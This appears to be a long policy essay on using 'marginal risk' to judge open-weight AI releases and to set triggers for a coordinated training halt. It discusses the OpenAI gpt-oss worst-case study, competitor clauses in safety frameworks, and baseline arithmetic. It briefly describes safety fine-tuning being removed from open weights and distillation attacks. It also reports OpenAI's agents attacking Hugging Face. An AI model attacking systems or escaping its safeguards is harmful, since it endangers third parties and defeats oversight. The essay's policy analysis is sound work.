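*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, gave marginal risk its usual form for AI. The paper sets out six steps for assessing how much open models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. The analyst then estimates the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences against the threat, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The last two steps are to judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

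For a biological weapon, the threat might be a small group trying to make a known pathogen. The existing risk is what that group could do with published papers and a search engine. Existing defences include the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Evidence of added risk would ideally come from a controlled trial, and the analyst would then consider whether stricter checks on orders could cancel out that added risk. Kapoor and colleagues found the research available at the time too limited to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons.

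The marginal risk framework was originally a demand for better evidence. Some people who gave early warnings about open models reported that a model could produce alarming information without checking whether a search engine could produce it too. Other open-weight models were not the main comparison at first, but developers added them as a baseline as they multiplied. This baseline supports a much weaker claim. Showing that a model adds little to what the internet offers is good evidence that it is safe to publish, but a model that adds little to what its competitors offer may still be dangerous if they are too.

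In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also used marginal risk in its report on models with widely available weights. It compared the risks of open weights with those of closed models and existing technology, and advised the government to monitor the evidence and be ready to act, but not to restrict open weights yet. Zhang notes that government bodies have since recognised limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but without a clear mechanism for deciding when to impose them. Zhang also cautions that marginal-risk results can mislead, because comparing them requires a shared baseline, which evaluators often struggle to establish.

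### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build a similar one from scratch. They trained a version of gpt-oss as such an attacker might, to comply with dangerous requests and to do as well as possible at biology with the help of a web browser.

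They compared this version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public one. The table gives the results on OpenAI's own four biology tests.

| Test | What it covers | Retrained gpt-oss against the open-weight models | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 |
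|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Clearly higher | Lower |

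Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models". They conceded that it might add a small amount of biological capability, and said their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. They also tested gpt-oss as it would be released, without browsing, which is the fairest comparison with the other open-weight models. On most tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near the same level.

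TroubleshootingBench fits this conclusion least well, because both the released and retrained versions of gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on it by a statistically significant margin. Its questions come from 52 protocols that PhD scientists had used in their own labs and that are not available online, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. A gain on such a test is arguably better evidence of new capability than a tie on one whose questions have been public for years. However, TroubleshootingBench is only one of four tests, and OpenAI wrote it.

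The results of SecureBio's four outside tests were slightly less reassuring. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, either of which could have narrowed the gap, are missing from this comparison because their developers released them after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

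Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison also favoured gpt-oss, because they retrained it for misuse but not the other models. They therefore underestimated the worst that an attacker could do with the others and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. Overstating the added risk is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to publish, but underestimating the other models would be less helpful to negotiators trying to establish how capable the open-weight baseline already was. The researchers also treated test scores as the only source of added risk, although they recognised that a model could matter more because it is easier to run or retrain. Such a model could add risk without scoring higher if far more people could use it.

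The case for publishing rested on absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology, so a retrained gpt-oss that trailed o3 on most tests was probably below it too. Because that threshold has a fixed baseline, this argument would be just as strong if no other open-weight model existed. The margin for error was not large, however, because OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology only the month before. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to keep considering absolute risk too, since a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High or Critical levels without a clear jump in any single release.

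### Why Reflection rated Beam "Limited"

Reflection relied much more heavily on the open-weight baseline when it assessed Beam in 2026. Its Open Safety Framework has separate ratings for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Reflection rated Beam "Limited" in all four. According to Reflection, this means the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the range of threats "relative to comparable open-weight models".

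The biology rating follows almost directly from that definition. Beam's test scores were broadly similar to those of the other twelve models, it refused more dangerous requests than most of them, and people in the small planning trial did no better with it than with Kimi K3. Reflection therefore found Beam's contribution "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", and added that barriers outside the model make misuse difficult and that comparable capability is already widely available. Reflection used the same reasoning for the chemistry rating but had less evidence.

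If the test results are roughly right, this is a sound answer to whether Beam makes the world more dangerous than it was the day before its release. It doesn't show how dangerous the world already was. Beam would get the same rating whether the best open-weight models let one novice in a thousand build a weapon or one in three. The word "comparable" narrows the test further. If it means models of similar capability, a small difference is almost guaranteed. Any of the thirteen models could have been rated "Limited" by comparison with the other twelve, and a government that read all thirteen assessments would still not know whether the models posed a serious danger.

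Reflection's highest rating, "Critical", is also relative, at least for cyberattacks. A model receives that rating only if it makes a decisive contribution that would have been impossible with a released open model or with a frontier model that lacks robust safeguards. A poorly safeguarded closed model can therefore keep a later open-weight model below "Critical", even though the closed model's developer might soon fix its safeguards and the open weights would remain available.

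Reflection's loss-of-control rating does judge the model itself, by considering whether people can still monitor it, evaluate it and intervene in what it does. A model that resisted correction would therefore be a concern even if its competitors did the same. An equivalent criterion for biology would set a limit on how much help a model may give, regardless of whether other models provide it.

Reflection's evidence was also weaker than OpenAI's on the effects of retraining, which users can do with open weights. OpenAI's main results came from a version of gpt-oss that it had retrained for misuse. Reflection ran its published biology tests with each model's recommended settings and counted Beam's refusals in its favour, although users can remove them. The comparison would not change if retraining improved every model equally, but if it improved Beam more than the others, the rating would be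 too favourable.

### Clauses about less careful competitors

Companies also apply marginal reasoning to closed models when they reserve the right to relax their own rules because a competitor has not followed similar ones. Under "Marginal risk" in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

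The clause lets OpenAI lower the protection it requires once a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it does not change the thresholds themselves. A model still counts as High in biology by comparison with the tools of 2021, however many dangerous models other developers have published since. OpenAI's advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are good enough, so competitors' behaviour counts even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause.

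OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and between two closed developers it should help. If both have adopted the same clause, only the more protective one can use it, and it must stop lowering its safeguards before they reach the other's level. Open-weight models weaken this condition considerably, because once a user has removed a model's refusals, almost any filter on a closed model is more protective. OpenAI's use of the clause then depends mainly on its own judgement that overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

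The wording covers Critical models as well as High ones. On a natural reading, the clause would let OpenAI lower the safeguards required to end a halt on a Critical model, and so resume development sooner, if a competitor already had such a model with weaker protections. OpenAI does not state this consequence. By November 2026 it had introduced written safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It does not appear to have published the framework revision that was under way in August, so the April 2025 clause seems to still apply.

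Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision from October 2024. If another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself, reasoning that it would then add only a small amount to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more protective than the competitor. The duty to press for regulation, which OpenAI's policy lacks, is the only condition in either policy aimed at the shared danger.

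Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to its safeguards unless a competitor's conduct gave it a reason to loosen them. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, makes some commitments conditional on competitors' conduct from the start. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3 commits Anthropic to less if there is no agreement to halt, but its conditional commitments are better suited to a coordinated halt, which requires each party to promise to act when the others do.

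### Arguments for and against the marginal comparison

The main argument for marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. If Reflection had kept Beam private, a person looking for help with a weapon would have downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. The decision would have deprived scientists and companies of a useful model without protecting anyone. A second argument is that a rule that ignores alternatives would block a model that refuses more dangerous requests than the public models do. This argument has limited force because malicious users will still choose the less cautious models. A more cautious model can still help if most people use it, since some dangerous requests come from people who would not look for an alternative.

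Claims about marginal risk also appear easier to support than claims about absolute risk, though a finding of no marginal risk is still a claim that something is absent. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. If so, a developer may never be able to prove that a model's absolute risk is low, whereas it can quickly compare two models' scores. But two models whose scores are statistically indistinguishable may still differ, and small or noisy tests make an evaluator more likely to miss the difference. Wallace and colleagues warn that the uncertainty on some of their tests is several percentage points wide. OpenAI's framework also treats any single attempt to measure a model's capability as a lower bound, since users later find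 better ways to use the model. For open weights, that applies to both the new model and the baseline, and they may not improve by the same amount.

The most serious objection to judging models by marginal risk is that every developer can point to the others. Reflection can cite Kimi K3, Moonshot AI can cite GLM-5.2, and Z.ai can cite both. Each may be telling the truth, and then none has a reason to withhold its model. Defenders of marginal risk can reply that one developer withholding its model does change very little, and that blaming any single developer for the danger would not reduce it either. On this view, the remedy is to get all the developers to act together.

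The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case with the same structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter alone changes the outcome, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. This suggests that an AI developer cannot excuse a release merely by showing that another developer was about to publish something equivalent.

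The order of events matters, though. If a dangerous model has been public for a year, a developer that publishes a similar one is closer to someone who fires after the victim has died. This makes the appeal to joint harm much weaker and the marginal argument for release much stronger. But Parfit's case fits well when several developers are racing towards a capability none has reached, because they can still avoid the harm if they all stop. Releasing a model that repeats existing capability can therefore be defensible on marginal grounds even when training the next generation is not.

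### One release and a whole field

Suppose 30 people in 100 can complete the harmless exercise with the best open-weight model now available, and five developers each expect to publish a model within a year that would raise the figure to 45. If one developer stops, the other four carry on and the figure still reaches 45, so a separate assessment of any one developer would put its effect at zero. If all five stop, the figure stays at 30. Their combined effect is therefore 15 successes per hundred, even though the separate assessments add up to zero.

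In symbols, with N for the full group of developers, the two quantities are:

effect of developer i = R(all of N continue) − R(all of N except i continue)

joint effect = R(all of N continue) − R(none of N continue)

Release decisions should be based on a model's marginal risk, and a decision to propose a coordinated halt on the joint effect of all developers' models. A developer can honestly report a marginal risk of zero even when the developers' releases are very harmful together, so a government can accept every such report and still have good reason to propose a halt. The reports also do not establish that the joint effect is large, which depends on how much more capable the next models would be and how much of the extra capability would reach people who want to misuse it.

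The joint effect in the example also excludes the 20 successes that existing open-weight models add to the 10 that people achieve with the internet alone, because a halt would not remove those models. If only four of the five developers stop, the fifth still raises the figure to 45. The four would then have achieved a delay at most, and only if any of them would have reached that figure before the fifth.

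A marginal comparison can support a pause by one developer when the danger comes largely from its own models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face the month before, and it had early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI could reduce that risk by stopping, whatever its competitors did, because the risk came from its own models in its own research systems. A pause by one developer does little to limit help with weapons once similar models are public, because a would-be attacker still has nearly the same choices.

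OpenAI has since called for rules that also bind its competitors. According to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, the company proposed at the end of November that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies do not suffer commercially. OpenAI's first criterion would be whether people can monitor a model's behaviour, and the proposal as reported does not mention biological or chemical weapons. But shared thresholds would remove much of the reason for a competitor clause, since no participant could cite another's weaker safeguards.

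If the parties to a halt kept their existing company policies, a model released by a developer outside the agreement could give each of them a reason to relax its own safeguards while the halt was still in force. The agreement would need its own rule on who confirms that the outside model is as capable as a party claims, and on whether confirmation permits weaker safeguards, renewed training or neither.

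## How a rising baseline changes when a trigger fires

A halt based on marginal risk would require comparing new models with a baseline of open-weight models, which are themselves improving. The parties can raise the baseline with each open-weight release or freeze it at an agreed date. At the same rate of progress, the halt could begin on the day of signature if the baseline is frozen, but might never begin if it keeps rising.

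### Frozen and marginal triggers

Let C(t) be the capability of the best new model at time t, B(t) the capability of the best open-weight model available at that time, and B₀ a baseline frozen at an agreed date. B₀ could be what people achieve with the internet alone, as in an absolute trigger, or the level of the best open-weight model on the day the parties sign. F and M are the amounts the parties agree on:

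frozen trigger fires when C(t) − B₀ ≥ F

marginal trigger fires when C(t) − B(t) ≥ M

The frozen condition depends only on how much the best model has improved since the baseline date, whereas the marginal condition depends on how far that model is ahead of those the public can download. The marginal condition can therefore remain unmet indefinitely while the best model and the public ones all improve.

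OpenAI's High threshold uses a frozen baseline of tools from 2021. Anterola and colleagues also argue for a frozen baseline in their proposed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by making progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. They want evaluators to fit that trend to a fixed period, such as 2024, because a trend that kept including recent data would rise with any acceleration, and evaluators might never see a break from it. By their estimate, Anthropic's models improved by 16.4 points a year on a general capability index in the baseline period and by 43.6 points a year in the run-up to Claude Mythos Preview, which is 2.7 times the trend and well below the threshold. With the baseline frozen, a later model would cross the threshold at 82 points a year. If evaluators adopted the faster rate as the new trend, the model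 would need to reach 218 points a year.

### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. It measures general capability, not weapons uplift, so the example below is only illustrative. The example assumes closed and open-weight models both gain 15 points a year, with open-weight models always four months behind. The best open-weight model is then always 15 × 4/12 = 5 points below the best closed one.

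| | At signature | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best new model, C | 160 | 175 | 190 |
| Best open-weight model, B | 155 | 170 | 185 |
| Lead over current open-weight models, C − B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lead over the baseline frozen at signature, C − B₀ | 5 | 20 | 35 |

A marginal trigger set at 8 never fires, although capability rises by 30 points in two years. A frozen trigger set at 8 fires after about 73 days, and one set at 20 fires after a year. For comparison with the 30-point rise, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) at 159.

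The assumed growth is close to the recent pace. On Epoch's scores, the best closed model gained about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or 13 a year. But the assumed gap is too small. Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points between January and May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Its estimate of the lag, four months, is short for a gap that size because Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher to count as caught up, the lag is six months, which at 15 points a year gives a gap of 7.5 points.

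A marginal trigger set at 8 would therefore have been close to the real gap, so small changes would have switched it on and off. On the scores Epoch published in May 2026, the gap was about 6 points at the start of February. It passed 8 on February 19, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reached 9.5 in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. On April 7, Z.ai published GLM-5.1 and the gap fell to 7.8. The parties would have had to stop training in February and could have resumed 47 days later because the gap was 0.2 points below the trigger, even though the margin of error on each score spans about ten points. An evaluator who tested only in January and July would have missed the episode.

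The gap has been fairly steady on average. Epoch AI had measured it at about 7 points in October 2025. But a single release can move it a long way. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later Moonshot AI released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading developer jumps ahead with a new method, such as training models to reason, and the others then work out the method and catch up. If so, a marginal trigger would tend to fire after each breakthrough and lapse once others had copied it, by which time many more people would have the capability.

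### What happens once closed developers stop

A marginal trigger set at 4 fires at once in the worked example, because the gap is already 5. Suppose that closed developers stop training, that open-weight developers outside the agreement continue at 15 points a year, and that the halt lasts only while the condition holds. The time until it lapses is:

time to lapse = (gap when the halt starts − M) ÷ yearly open-weight progress

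The halt lasts (5 − 4) ÷ 15 of a year, or about 24 days. The closed developers may then resume, and if both groups again gain 15 points a year, the gap stays just under 4 and the trigger never fires again. The agreement has delayed the closed developers by 24 days without slowing the open-weight ones. Starting from the measured gap of 8 points, the halt would last about 97 days.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that open-weight developers can keep their pace on their own. The opposite assumption is that they only copy closed models, four months late. The first halt would be no longer in that case, because they would still have the last four months of closed progress to copy, and the gap would again fall below 4 after 24 days. If the closed developers never resumed, open-weight models would catch up after four months and then stop improving too, instead of overtaking the closed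 models.

If the closed developers resumed each time the condition lapsed, pure copying would turn the marginal trigger into a speed limit. With a lag of L, B(t) equals C(t − L), and the trigger fires when:

C(t) − C(t − L) ≥ M

In the example, closed models could gain at most 4 points in any four months, or 12 a year instead of 15. This would slow progress by a fifth but would not limit how far it could eventually go.

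The truth is probably between these extremes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. They can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers invent faster than rich ones. Some do reproduce the leaders' methods, and a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, but leaders also learn from smaller developers. Training on a rival's outputs looks most useful. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that it can cut the computing power needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

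A halt would deprive open-weight developers of new methods and new models to learn from, but they could still use the existing ones. If their progress slowed by half, the trigger in the example would lapse after about 49 days. For the trigger condition to hold for a year, their progress would have to slow to one point a year or less. Bringing open-weight developers into the halt would have a much larger effect, because B would also stop rising and the gap would stay at 5. The parties could also agree on a separate rule for ending the halt, so that a rise in the baseline would not end it automatically.

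### Many small releases

A moving baseline can also hide a large total increase from small steps. In the harmless exercise described earlier, 30 people in 100 succeed with the best open-weight model. Suppose a marginal trigger fires at 5 extra successes per hundred, and developers publish ten models in turn, each adding 4. No model fires the trigger, but by the tenth, 70 people in 100 succeed. If the baseline had been frozen at 30, the trigger would have fired at the second release, when 38 people in 100 succeeded.

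Each step would also be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 34% success rate from a 30% one, a trial would need roughly 2,100 people in each group, many times more than Hong and colleagues recruited for their laboratory trial. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evaluator can require either the average estimate or the top of its confidence interval to be below the limit. The second test is safer, but in a small trial it would often fail models that provide no uplift.

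Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. This would happen if the limit allowed each new model a fixed percentage increase over the last. They give a 10% gain on a single measure, such as accuracy, as an example of an increase that evaluators might detect but not consider significant. Ten successive gains of 10% would multiply the starting level by about 2.6. They would treat small gains as a reason for further testing, and they reject comparisons with a developer's own earlier open-weight models as grounds for release. Their objection to using existing models as the baseline is stronger for open-weight models because each release raises the baseline permanently.

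The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this accumulation a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts marginal comparisons with the fixed limits used for British nuclear plants, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. A plant that exceeds this limit is unacceptable even if there is already a dangerous one nearby. In its competitor clause, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI concedes that another developer's poorly safeguarded release could "significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm".

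Measuring from the closed frontier has a similar weakness. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. In the worked example, no open-weight model would qualify for that testing, because each is 5 points behind the best closed model when it is released, even though the last open-weight model scores 30 points higher than the first.

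### The faults of a frozen baseline

Measuring from a frozen baseline captures the whole increase, but if the baseline's date is early, models may already exceed the limit when the parties sign. On Epoch's scores, a trigger set 20 points above GPT-4 would have fired by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 passed the same mark in December 2025. An agreement signed in 2026 with that trigger would start with a halt, and the parties could do nothing to make the condition lapse, because stopping training does not make existing models less capable.

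Freezing the baseline on the day of signature mostly avoids this. In the worked example, the frozen condition starts at 5 points because closed models are already ahead, so the parties would need to set F above 5 to avoid stopping immediately. An open-weight model is also easier to preserve as a baseline than the internet. An evaluator can store the weights and give them to a comparison group years later, but can hardly recreate the web of 2021 for people who have since used chatbots.

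Capability measured from a frozen baseline also leaves out improvements in defence. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences and greater resilience could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. In an illustrative estimate from Anterola and colleagues' cyberattack model, AI adds $67.9 billion a year in harm if defenders don't use it. The estimate falls to $30.7 billion if AI defences offset three-quarters of the harm from the less skilled attackers, with attackers' models unchanged.

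Biology may offer less scope for this. Raman and colleagues observe that physical defences against biological and chemical attacks are often harder, slower and more expensive to build than software patches, and suggest drawing a firm line earlier for these weapons than for cyberattacks. If defences do improve, evaluators could keep the baseline tools fixed but rerun the trial under current conditions, such as stricter checks on DNA orders. The trigger could then lapse because the risk had fallen.

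| Baseline | What makes the trigger fire | What makes it stop | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | Enough help compared with having no AI | Better defences, if evaluators count them | Developers of new models; whoever designs the test |
| Best open-weight model on an agreed date | Enough progress since that date | Better defences, if evaluators count them | The same people, and the negotiators who choose the date |
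| Best open-weight model at the time of testing | The best new model pulling far enough ahead | Open-weight models catching up | All of these except the negotiators choosing a date, and any open-weight developer, including a hold-out |

In the last row, a developer that never signed the agreement can influence whether the signatories must stop, and might release a model to do so.

### The missing unit

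The formulas subtract one number from another, which works for index scores because Epoch puts every model on the same scale. Weapons uplift has no such scale. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) found that studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what baseline they use, how they score plans and how they decide that an effect matters. Subtracting one study's result from another's would therefore be meaningless.

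Whether a trigger fires can depend on the measure, even within a single study. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had non-experts write attack plans with or without a model, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The instructions in model-assisted plans sometimes matched expert quality across the domains, but the study confirmed material uplift, meaning a real improvement over public tools, only for radiological weapons. A biological trigger based on instruction quality might therefore have fired even though one based on material uplift would not have.

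The study also distinguished between helping people write a plan from scratch and helping them improve an existing one. The second is close to what a marginal trigger measures, which is how much a new model adds for someone who has already used an open-weight one. But people in the study made their first plans with an ordinary search engine. "Public tools" could naturally be read to include open-weight models, so two parties could sign the same wording and assume different baselines.

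Ratios depend on the baseline just as differences do. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, scores on written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with no model, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold increase the company treats as a warning sign. If the comparison groups were equivalent, scores with Opus 4.5 were only 8% higher than with Opus 4. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so even that 8% may be noise. A later model, Opus 4.6, appeared slightly less helpful, contrary to what a steadily rising index would suggest.

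Tests with a maximum score bias the marginal trigger towards not firing. As open-weight and closed models both approach the maximum, C − B shrinks towards zero, whatever the real difference between them. A frozen trigger on the same test can still fire, but only if its baseline was far enough below the maximum.

Negotiators can't solve this by borrowing a general index, because the lag between open and closed models varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and 4 months in general. Nobody has a comparable figure for weapons uplift. The agreement itself would have to specify the test, the participants, the scale, the margin of error and how often to test. Companies have not agreed on these matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that their policies also differ in how often they evaluate models and how much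 of a safety buffer they leave below each threshold. With a marginal trigger, a buffer of even a few points could decide whether a halt starts, because the whole gap between open and closed models may be no larger than that.

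## The argument that open availability makes the trigger moot

If open-weight models already exceed an absolute trigger when the parties sign, the halt begins at once. A critic can object that it also begins too late, because the models that worried the parties are on other people's computers and will stay there. Nobody appears to have published this objection in full about biological or chemical weapons, but several writers have published parts of it. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

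1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.
2. Released models already give the uplift that the trigger names.
3. A training halt prevents only further training.
4. A harm can justify a measure only if the measure reduces that harm.
5. This uplift therefore cannot justify a halt.

The closest published argument, Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, is about hacking. It claims that supporters of a pause "are already too late" because Chinese hackers have used an open-weight hacking system against Taiwanese government websites. This applies the second premise to cyberattacks. The article also relies on something like the fourth premise, since its main complaint is that a treaty or a pause cannot meaningfully reduce the risks.

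The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, which is about weapons of mass destruction, comes close to the first two premises. It argues that when a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or enforce the model's safeguards, so controls like those on nuclear material are "no longer sufficient". This is milder than calling such controls moot, and it concerns the use of models, not their training. The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* similarly argues that as open-weight models spread, the main task shifts from denying adversaries access to hardening systems against misuse.

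Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that supporters of open-source AI make a general version of this argument, in which governments should not try to stop dangerous models from spreading because doing so would be draconian and would not even work. She agrees that it would not work for long, but objects that their argument does not address the danger itself.

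The reconstructed argument is valid, but its conclusion rules out existing uplift only as the harm that justifies a halt. The same uplift could still trigger a halt that the parties want for another reason, or be something they can all agree on.

### Permanent files and changing harm

The first premise is true of weights. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* quotes a survey by Casper and colleagues, who write that open-weight models can "spread irreversibly". But the harm a model can do may change after its release. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

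The harm to expect from an openly available model can also fall after its release. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. For example, a country with better vaccines and faster outbreak detection can expect less harm from the same downloaded model.

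### Having the file and getting the help

To get real help with a weapon, a person who has downloaded a model still needs a machine that can run it and enough skill to ask good questions and notice bad answers. The model also has to stay reliable through a long task. The person then needs materials, somewhere to work and the will to go through with it.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, presents a mathematical model of release decisions that separates the date someone gets the weights from the date they can use them effectively. For a release that needs a lot of computing power, such as Kimi K3, effective access begins only when the hardware is also available. Someone without the hardware can use a copy hosted by a cloud company, but the company may be able to see their requests. The hardware obstacle will not last. Toner observes that a capability often goes from needing a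 world-class computing cluster to running on a laptop's gaming chip in only a couple of years.

Lack of skill is harder to overcome. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of the results. A chatbot could have explained the terms, but turning them into anything useful would still have taken exhausting effort. But Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that getting all the information in one answer is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably not finding them. The laboratory trial described earlier found no clear effect on how many novices finished the work, though it tested models from mid-2025.

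Making a weapon is also only part of an attack. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made enough sarin to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and could have killed many more if it had worked out how to release it. Most evaluations focus on production, and Götting says researchers understand the operational side less well. Current models are good at some kinds of logistics, so production tests may miss some of the help they give. Motive is a separate barrier. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain very rare.

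Commey's model also shows why it matters who is downloading. A sophisticated group has other routes to a capability, such as stealing weights or buying access through intermediaries. If λ is the yearly rate at which an actor finds a substitute, and q is how much the model helps that actor, an open release adds this much expected capability after t years:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Release adds about 39% of q after one year for sophisticated adversaries, using Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95, because most of them would have found a substitute anyway. It adds nearly all of q for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route. But they are also the most likely to lack the hardware and skill to use what they download, so the second premise is weakest for the group to which release adds the most.

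The premise is therefore probably true of a trigger based on test scores, but nobody has shown that it is true of a trigger based on what people with little training can achieve. Opponents of a halt can argue that today's models give no real uplift, or that the uplift is already so widespread that a halt would come too late, but they cannot consistently argue both about the same people and the same threshold. If the models give no real uplift, a trigger defined by real uplift has not been met.

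### Whether halting the frontier slows open-weight models

The third premise is true by definition, but "further training" includes the training of the next open-weight models. A halt stops the developers of those models directly if they join it, and may still slow them if they don't, because they learn from developers of closed models.

The best-documented way of learning is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic claims that the progress of such companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken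 from American models, but it competes with them and was using the claim to defend export controls on chips.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The article puts these developers three to six months behind the best American models, and cites an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that the gap could almost double without distillation. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result.

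Developers copy ideas as well as outputs. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an unnamed source who believes DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows others that something is possible, and they work hard to reproduce it. A halt would end new demonstrations of this kind.

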